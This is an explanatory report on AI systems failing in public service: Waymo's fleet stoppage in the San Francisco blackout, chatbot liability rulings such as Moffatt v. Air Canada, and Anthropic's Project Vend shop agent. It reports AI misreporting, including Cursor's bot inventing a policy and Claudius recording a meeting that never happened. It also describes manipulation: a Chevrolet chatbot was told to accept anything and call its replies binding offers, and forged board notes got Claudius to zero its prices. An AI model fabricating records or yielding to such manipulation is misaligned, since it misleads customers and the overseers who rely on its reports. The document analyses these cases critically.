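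Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting for a reply.

The blackout overloaded a second group of Waymo's staff, those who answer the company's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because 911 calls were about 40% above average that day. They had faced the same problem on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

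Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. It is hard to decide when that was. One car in a fire crew's way at 2:20 p.m. was weak evidence of a fleet-wide problem. By 5 p.m. Waymo also had the surge in requests and the dispatchers' calls as evidence, but it took almost another hour to act.

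Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The cars already out still had to park or return to a depot, and many presumably had to cross dark intersections to get there. A fleet operator therefore has to act while its cars can still move.

### A safe stop is not always a safe state

A car makes a safe stop if it comes to rest without hitting anything, but it is in a safe state only if it can stay there without endangering anyone, including people outside the car. For example, a car that halts at a dark intersection protects its passenger from a collision but may be blocking an ambulance.

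At 5:14 p.m. the city sent out an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a fire in Chinatown, where another Waymo car blocked one of the units. A dispatcher called at 5:43 to have the car removed and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo about the fire, the first of five such messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

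The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes. SFMTA admits that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout, which would have caused jams anyway. The ambulance and fire unit cases are clearer because the records show what blocked them.

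Firefighters' procedure for such cars is to try hand signals first. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. These steps take people away from the emergency, and the last one works only if the car has a steering wheel. SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that responders would have to tow vehicles built without human controls, which could make a fleet-wide failure much worse.

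Waymo's passengers, who could reach its support staff through the app or a screen in the car, had chosen to use the service, but the patient waiting for the ambulance had not. A measure such as time to reach a human would leave that patient out if it counted only customers.

A better fallback would have the car wait out of traffic. For example, it could look for a place at the kerb if nobody replies within a minute. Sometimes there will be no free kerb, and a car that cannot determine whether an intersection is safe should not drive through just because the minute is up. But a time limit would at least make the car's designers decide what it should do when no human is available.

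### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two technical changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark signals and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. In the example with 800 cars, halving the requests would be enough to prevent the queue, so the first change could work well in another blackout.

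Neither change would necessarily help if something other than a blackout made many vehicles ask for help at once. As Waymo describes it, the alert responds to questions about dark signals, so a flood or an earthquake that left the traffic lights working might not trigger it. An alert based on all requests for help would cover more kinds of events.

At the March hearing Waymo apologised and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritise the most urgent problems. It would not say how many people it had added. The emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to build their "avoid the area" messages into its software, but its representative could not commit to that during the hearing. The city had sent two such messages about the Chinatown fire before the dispatcher called.

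### What California asked for and ordered

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) began asking Waymo about the blackout in January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers the company's initial silence. Waymo first claimed that its data on stops was confidential, then voluntarily released the totals on 30 January but continued to claim confidentiality for its regular reports. The CPUC had earlier noted that its programmes did not require detailed information about cars that stop when they should be moving. It now collects such data, but San Francisco cannot see where the stops happened or how long they lasted, which it needs to know to plan for the next emergency.

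The city asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and to test them in exercises with local agencies. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address. It also opposed a standard for how quickly customer support must answer passengers, because staffing and response times may vary as fleets grow and cars can handle more problems without help. That objection is fair against a fixed number of staff per car, but much weaker against a limit on waiting time, which a company could meet by adding staff or reducing the number of requests.

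California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, which a 2024 state law, AB 1777, already required from July 2026. Local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. Companies must report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit fleet size when public safety requires it.

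The 30-second limit applies to a firefighter's call but not to a car's request for advice. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), a January draft, requires a company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but the section sets no minimum number or maximum wait. California DMV's *Second Modified Regulatory Text* applies the same requirements to fleets in commercial service. A company could therefore comply with a plan that works only on ordinary days. A regulator could learn more by asking how long cars would wait if half the fleet requested help within ten minutes.

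The draft also requires that an assistant be able to bring a car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path". This guarantees a safe stop but may leave the car in a traffic lane. A separate provision partly addresses this by requiring that assistants be able to have the car moved when an emergency official asks.

The California DMV had planned to require an individual permit for every remote assistant. It dropped the idea after companies objected, reasoning that assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Remote drivers, who can perform some or all of the driving, still need a permit. Permits for assistants would not have shortened the queue in December, because the problem was the number of requests, not the quality of the advice.

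### Later stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars apparently stopped because of a problem in Baidu's own system, not in the city around them.

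The stops in Wuhan left even the passengers at risk. Some cars froze in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Police recorded no injuries. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, including to Baidu's competitors, and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

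Waymo had another mass stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July. After the fireworks, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Popa (2026) also reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that the cars blocked traffic. Unlike the December fire, the fireworks had a known date, so Waymo could have kept more cars away from the area.

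Waymo prepared better for a storm on 18 November. It tracked the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much the preparation helped without a count of the stops. Reducing the fleet means fewer requests for help and fewer cars that could block traffic, but also fewer rides in bad weather, when people may want them most.

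That same week Waymo also showed graceful degradation, reducing its service without stopping it. The DMV had barred its cars from California's freeways after they drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had allowed it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Passengers could still get a ride, but on slower roads.

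## Keeping a chatbot's promises: Moffatt v. Air Canada

When a chatbot misstates a company's refund rules, neither side may notice until the customer asks for the money, whereas everyone on the street could see Waymo's stalled cars. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in the Canadian province of British Columbia, had to decide who should bear the loss from such an error. The claim was for only $880, but lawyers still compare newer rulings with the decision.

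### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website. According to that page, the airline did not accept applications after the trip.

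Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home. They also phoned Air Canada on 11 November, the day the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and an employee told them that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Speaking to a person didn't help, because Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot.

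Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. The ruling came 15 months after the first application.

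### The airline's argument and the ruling

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It gave no reasons for this argument, which, taken literally, would also have freed it from responsibility for what its human employees told customers. The claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, often attributed to the airline, was a paraphrase by Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

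He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it.

| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| An untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page |
| Negligence | The airline did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
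| Reasonable reliance | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| Loss caused by the reliance | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

The finding of negligence rests on little evidence. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not examine how it was built or tested. Good test records might have given the airline a better argument.

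Rivers accepted $380 as the bereavement fare because the airline, which knew its own fares, offered no other figure. After adding taxes and charges, he awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price paid and the discounted price. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The award seems to be $20 too low because of two $10 errors. On the tribunal's own figures, the two tickets cost $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. The discounted flight to Toronto should have come to $464.23, but he used $474.23.

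### What the ruling leaves open

Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out that the Moffatt ruling is not a court decision and does not bind any court, even in British Columbia. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" and found the analysis rather superficial.

Rivers did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract for its deployer. Contract came up only in Air Canada's defence that it was protected by its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers. The airline didn't give the tribunal the relevant part of the tariff. On the same mailing list, Low wondered what those terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. Another airline could still raise the same defence and supply the relevant terms.

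It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A company that uses a language model cannot check every possible answer in advance, as it could with pre-written ones, so a court would have to decide how much testing and monitoring amounts to reasonable care.

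### Four ways to hold a company to its agent's words

Misrepresentation was Moffatt's route, but a customer or a regulator may have others. The details vary from country to country.

| Route | Main question | Usual result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Would a reasonable customer take the agent's words as the company's offer, and did this one accept? | The customer gets what the agent promised | In common-law countries, a promise usually binds only if the customer gives something in return |
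| Misrepresentation | Did the customer reasonably rely on a careless false statement? | The customer recovers the loss | A customer who did nothing differently has lost nothing |
| Agency, by analogy | Did the company make it look as if the agent had authority? | The company is bound as if an employee had spoken | Software is not a legal person |
| Consumer law | Did the company mislead consumers or obstruct their rights? | Orders to stop, fines and sometimes compensation | A regulator or consumer association may have to act |

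Suppose an airline's AI agent promises a traveller a nonexistent $300 hotel voucher with a flight, and the traveller therefore chooses that flight over an equally good one that costs $40 less. The airline owes $300 if the promise became part of the contract, but only about $40 for misrepresentation, because the traveller would otherwise have taken the cheaper flight. In Moffatt's case the two amounts were about the same because Rivers measured the loss by the discount the chatbot had described.

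A contract claim is also the natural route for a customer who has paid for an order that an agent never completes. A refund promised after the sale is harder to enforce as a contract, because the customer has usually given nothing new in exchange.

The law of agency already covers employees who exceed their instructions. If a manager privately tells a shop assistant never to give more than 10% off, and the assistant agrees to 15%, the shop usually has to accept the sale because the customer could not have known about the limit. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the law to treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. The analogy is useful because it bases the company's liability on what the customer could see. If an AI agent promised a customer a $150 refund, a secret instruction forbidding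 refunds over $100 would not protect the deployer.

### Courts in Germany and China

The closest parallel to Moffatt is a German case. Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website to schedule appointments and answer questions. The chatbot told people that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles that neither doctor held (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). A consumer association sued. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot's answers counted as the company's own conduct under unfair competition law (Härting, *A chatbot gone astray*).

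The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and awarded the association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, €260 plus interest. Under the judgment, which the association has published, the managing directors could be detained for up to two years in total for repeated violations. Unlike a misrepresentation claim, the case did not require a patient who had relied on the false titles, so it also brought no compensation for any patient.

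DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses the Hamm ruling alongside Moffatt and sees signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a website. Hamm carries more weight because it comes from a higher court. However, the judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

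A Chinese court, by contrast, declined to enforce a chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus, Sixth Tone reports. When Liang challenged the answer, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and that its output therefore cannot be a binding offer, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. Neither side appealed.

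Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that the court refused to treat the AI as the provider's agent or representative and judged the provider by whether it had been at fault. This reasoning rejects liability through contract or agency, but it contradicts Moffatt less directly than it might seem, because Rivers also based liability on the company's carelessness and did not need the chatbot to have intentions. Liang also sued the firm that developed and ran a general-purpose chatbot, which can hardly check every fact about every university, whereas an airline can be expected to know its own refund policy. A Chinese court could fully accept the Hangzhou ruling and still find a careless airline liable.

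### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 a programmer got the sales chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, to write computer code. Many others joined in after the screenshots spread, according to Futurism. One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted.

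The dealer did not honour the deal and removed the chatbot. No court appears to have ruled on whether the deal was legally binding. Another report in the AI Incident Database mentions that it was not, which is almost certainly right. The chatbot's statement that the offer was binding does not settle the question.

The dealer's best defence would have been that the offer was an obvious mistake. In general, a customer cannot hold a seller to an offer that the customer knows, or ought to know, is an error. Bakke knew that the dealer did not mean to sell a car for a dollar, because he had written the chatbot's lines himself. A claim for misrepresentation would fail because he could not reasonably have relied on those lines. The agency analogy doesn't help Bakke either, since a customer who knows that a salesman has no authority cannot rely on apparent authority, and Bakke was not a misled consumer.

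The same defence would have been weak against Moffatt, because a 90-day period for sending in paperwork is a normal business practice and Moffatt had not led the chatbot to offer one. Harder cases lie in between. If a chatbot offers a $60,000 car for $54,000 unprompted, most buyers would assume the price was an ordinary discount. At $6,000, a buyer should suspect a missing zero and ask. The defence depends on how plausible the offer is to that customer, so a trade buyer who knows the market has less excuse than someone buying a first car.

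### Can a disclaimer protect the company?

Many chat windows carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. Air Canada did not rely on one, but it similarly argued that Moffatt should have used the link to check the chatbot's answer. Rivers rejected that argument. A general warning would have helped Moffatt little more than the link did, because it does not show which answers are wrong.

Google tried a similar defence in Munich after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Heaton reports that Google argued users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court was not persuaded. LG München I (2026), a regional court, held on 28 May that the summaries were Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for them. The ruling concerns damage to the publishers' reputations, so it does not settle what a company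 owes customers who rely on its chatbot. Still, it suggests that a general warning won't excuse a confident false statement.

A specific notice is more useful. If the chat window states that the agent cannot approve refunds and that staff will confirm any refund by email, a customer who spends the money before the email arrives has a weaker claim. The notice must be true. If the agent approves refunds every day, customers will sensibly ignore it, and a court may too. A deployer also cannot warn customers against relying on the agent for anything at all, because it put the agent there to answer their questions.

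### Cursor's invented rule

Some false statements are not promises that the company could honour. In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI programming tool, found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support. According to *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025), an AI bot named "Sam" emailed back that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature." The user posted the answer on Reddit, and other customers announced that they were cancelling.

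Three hours after the post, a Cursor representative replied that there was no such policy and that customers could use several machines. The company was investigating whether a security change had caused the logouts. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the cofounder Michael Truell apologised. Truell also wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company had fully refunded the user who first complained. According to eWeek, Cursor later fixed the logout problem and began to label AI replies from its support address.

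The bot may have garbled a real rule. In the Cursor forum thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, someone who appears to work for Cursor confirms that customers may use the program on only one machine at a time, but says the company wants to support people who own several. The difference matters to a programmer who works on a desktop at the office and a laptop at home. It also shows why a deployer needs one written version of each rule for staff and agent to share.

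Cursor corrected the mistake quickly and publicly, but its reply on Reddit reached only people who read the site. Neither Goldman nor Fisher describes any attempt to find other customers who had received the same answer. A customer who bought a second subscription because of Sam's email would have a fairly clear claim to a refund, while one who cancelled after reading about the email on Reddit would have a weaker claim, since the company had not told them anything. Cursor could remedy either case at little cost by refunding the extra subscription or letting the customer return on the old terms.

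### What the UK regulator expects

In the UK, a company in Cursor's position could have to answer to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. Companies should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. The email from "Sam" would probably have failed that test.

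The CMA wants businesses to test the agent before launch and prepare it to respect cancellation rights, contract terms and consumers' rights over faulty goods. After launch, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its conversations and any complaints. When the agent gets something wrong, the business should correct its instructions or procedures quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

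Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate affected consumers. The CMA can impose these fines directly under a 2024 act, whether a person or an AI agent made the misleading claim, according to Ashurst's *Free agent*. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the law it explains is.

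The CMA does not say how many conversations a business should review, or how fast "quickly" is. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 chats a day and gives a wrong refund deadline in one of every 1,000. Staff read a random 100 chats a day and always recognise the mistake. They have about a 10% chance of finding an example each day, so finding the first takes about ten days on average, and by then the agent has misled about 100 customers. Complaints can reveal the problem sooner if somebody compares them with what the agent wrote.

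The guidance also focuses mostly on preventing future mistakes. In its example of an agent that overlooks a company's extended returns policy, the CMA tells the business to refine the agent's prompts and workflows, but not to find the customers the agent has already turned away. Those customers may still be entitled to refunds, and many will not know it.

Regulatory enforcement matters because few people would pursue $650 for 15 months, as Moffatt did. If one misled customer in 20 makes a successful claim, the company pays for about a twentieth of the harm, and that may cost less than fixing the agent.

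### Does honouring mistakes invite manipulation?

Companies can reasonably object that if they had to honour every false statement a chatbot made, people would try to get chatbots to make them. The number of people who flocked to the Chevrolet chatbot shows how fast a trick can spread. People could also use software to try the same trick on thousands of websites, and honest customers would eventually pay for the losses through higher prices.

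None of these rulings covers every statement a chatbot makes, and a rule that did would be a bad one. The requirement of reasonable reliance protected Moffatt and would have defeated a claim by Bakke. The harder problem is a customer who knows the real policy and keeps asking until the agent makes a plausible mistake. If an agent misstates a deadline in 2% of conversations, someone who asks in 20 separate conversations has a 33% chance of getting the wrong answer at least once, and the screenshot would look exactly like Moffatt's.

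The company has better evidence than the customer in such a dispute. It can use its logs to find the other 19 conversations, if the customer was logged in, and to detect a forged screenshot. It should therefore keep the logs for at least as long as customers can bring claims, and give customers a copy of their own chats so that an honest person doesn't lose because they didn't take a screenshot.

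The deployer also chose the system and decides what it can do. The Decoder treats the Chevrolet case as a warning about chatbots that companies have not properly configured and tested, and that have too much freedom in what they say. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes trying the same trick on Ford dealers' chatbots without success. Another wording might have worked, but the test shows that a dealer did not have to accept the weakness Bakke exploited.

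Some limits hold even if a customer tricks the model. The dealer's software can take every price from the stock database and block any message that contains a different one. It can require an employee's approval for discounts above a set amount, and the agent can tell the customer that the offer is provisional until an employee approves it. For refund rules, the software can insert the company's exact published text instead of letting the model paraphrase it. Such limits make the agent less flexible and send more customers to staff. A company that prefers the flexibility benefits from lower costs and more sales, so it is fair for the company to pay when a plausible mistake costs an honest customer money.

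## Unfinished orders: the shop run by Anthropic's agent

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which gave one wrong answer in one conversation, an agent that runs a shop has to keep track of many promises for weeks. It may take a customer's money on Monday, order the goods on Tuesday and need to notice on Friday that they haven't arrived. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, tried this in 2025 with Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop for employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

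### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a first phase that lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes on matters such as its cash balance.

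Many customers tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave, but it made some mistakes without being provoked. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented on Venmo, a payment app. Anyone who did so would have thought they had paid, but the shop would have received nothing. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone did.

Claudius also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. It handed out discount codes and let customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

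On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never taken place. The false note is more worrying than the promise because Claudius used its notes as its memory, and an agent that makes this kind of error can also record an order it never placed.

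### Better tools and a poor manager

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared on 18 December. By then the agent had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then to 4.5, and it ran two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs had also changed its tools and instructions.

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| A database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | The agent lost track of its dealings |
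| The purchase cost of every item in stock, always visible | It sold goods at a loss |
| A required check of prices and delivery times before it answered a request | It quoted low prices and unrealistic delivery dates |
| Links for collecting payment before it placed an order | Customers could order special goods and not pay |
| Reminders that the agent could set for itself | It had no prompt to return to a task later |

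Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised prices and lengthened waits, but the agent's promises became more realistic.

Collecting payment first protects the shop but shifts risk to the customer, who loses money as well as time if the agent forgets the order. The agent still could not pay suppliers itself, because a human was meant to check every purchase. This was a sensible limit on its spending, but it meant the shop could hold a customer's money while the order waited for a member of staff.

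Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic counts those refunds as lost revenue and suspects that the shop made money despite its manager. Some of the refunds may not deserve that criticism, because a shop owes customers their money back when it can't deliver what they paid for. Anthropic does not separate these refunds from generous ones.

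Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and missed many of the same problems. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and withdrew the offer only after another employee objected. Besides stocking the shelves, staff repeatedly had to resolve the agents' problems with customers.

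Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, the second time with forged board meeting notes. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

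### A shop with a three-year lease

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run, including a café in Stockholm. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit. One of Luna's mistakes was ordering too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

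Luna has commitments to suppliers as well as customers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post the shop's agent wrote 13 days into the venture, mentions consignment deals. Under such a deal, a supplier normally leaves goods with a shop and is paid only when they sell. If the agent loses track of one, an artist may be left without the painting or the payment. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. They could presumably keep selling if Luna stopped, but they might not know which artists the shop owed money.

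Luna's worst memory lapse concerned its own staff. It wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna needed a prompt to check its memory, not more storage, because the policy was already there.

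### Charged but not ordered

Suppose a customer orders a tungsten cube for $60. The agent charges the customer's card, but its server crashes before the agent orders the cube from the wholesaler. The agent restarts with no memory of the charge. If it finds the customer's request unanswered, it may treat the request as new and charge another $60, so the customer pays $120 for one cube. If it reads only new messages, it will never order the cube, and the customer will have paid $60 for nothing.

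The first protection is a durable log, a record kept on storage that survives a crash. The shop's software has to write an entry before and after each step. If it wrote only afterwards, a crash just after the charge would leave no record of the charge in the log.

The second protection is an idempotency key, a label that stops a request from being carried out twice. The software sends the charge for order 1042 with the key "1042-charge", and the payment company stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the company returns the stored result and does not charge the card again.

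| When the agent stops | Last entry in the log | What the software does after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the charge | About to charge $60 | Sends the charge with the key "1042-charge" |
| After the charge, before it logs the result | About to charge $60 | Sends the same request with the same key and gets the first result back |
| After it logs the charge, before it orders the cube | Charged $60 | Orders the cube with the key "1042-supply" |
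| After it orders the cube, before it logs the reply | About to order one cube | Repeats the order with the same key |

The log alone could not prevent a double charge, because its last entry is "About to charge $60" whether or not the customer has paid. The key makes it safe to repeat the request in either case.

If the wholesaler has no cubes left, the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets an earlier step it can't erase. Here, the shop refunds $60, and the refund has its own key so that another crash doesn't cause a second refund. The refund doesn't undo everything, so a customer who wanted the cube for a birthday on Friday also needs to hear on Tuesday that it isn't coming.

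These methods predate AI agents, and a language model can break them in new ways. An ordinary program repeats a step exactly, but a restarted model may apply a 10% discount and submit a charge for $54, or make up a new key, which the payment company would treat as a new purchase. Ordinary software should therefore create the key and store the exact amount, and the model should not be able to change either. The software should also write the log itself, from the payment company's replies, because Claudius's notes included a meeting that never happened. It should read the log automatically at every restart, as Andon Labs had to arrange for Luna's attendance policy.

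A payment company may delete keys after a day or so. After a long stoppage, the software should therefore look up the payment before it repeats a charge. A wholesaler that takes orders by email probably doesn't use keys, so the shop can put the order number in every email and ask whether the first email arrived before sending the order again.

The shop could also change the sequence by placing a hold on $60, ordering the cube, and collecting the money once the wholesaler confirms. If work stops before the shop orders the cube, the hold expires and the customer loses nothing, even if nobody remembers the order. In return, the shop risks the hold expiring after it has bought the cube but before it collects the money.

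The shop must also have a way to find orders that never restart. Every hour, a simple program could list the customers who have paid but whose goods nobody has ordered, and alert an employee. It could refund customers whose goods are still not ordered after a day. The program should not need a language model, so that it keeps working during a supplier outage like the one that affected Zendesk.

### Proof of permission

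The payment protocols that technology companies introduced in 2025 deal mainly with an earlier step, which is showing that the buyer gave an agent permission to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this permission in digitally signed documents called mandates, which can limit what the agent may buy or fix the exact goods and price. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, the buyer's agent passes the seller a payment token that only that seller can use, up to a maximum amount. The seller takes the payment and fulfils the order through its own systems, so it is the natural party to complete or refund an interrupted purchase.

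Proof of permission would only partly help the customer who asked for the tungsten cube. A signed mandate for one cube at $60 is good evidence against a second charge, and a token with a total limit of $60 would block that charge. But the mandate doesn't show whether the shop ever ordered the cube, so the shop still needs its own log.

Broad permission can also let an agent buy something its owner doesn't want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. Each agent interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes and then negotiated without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The employees exchanged the goods in person, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent stops halfway through arranging delivery.

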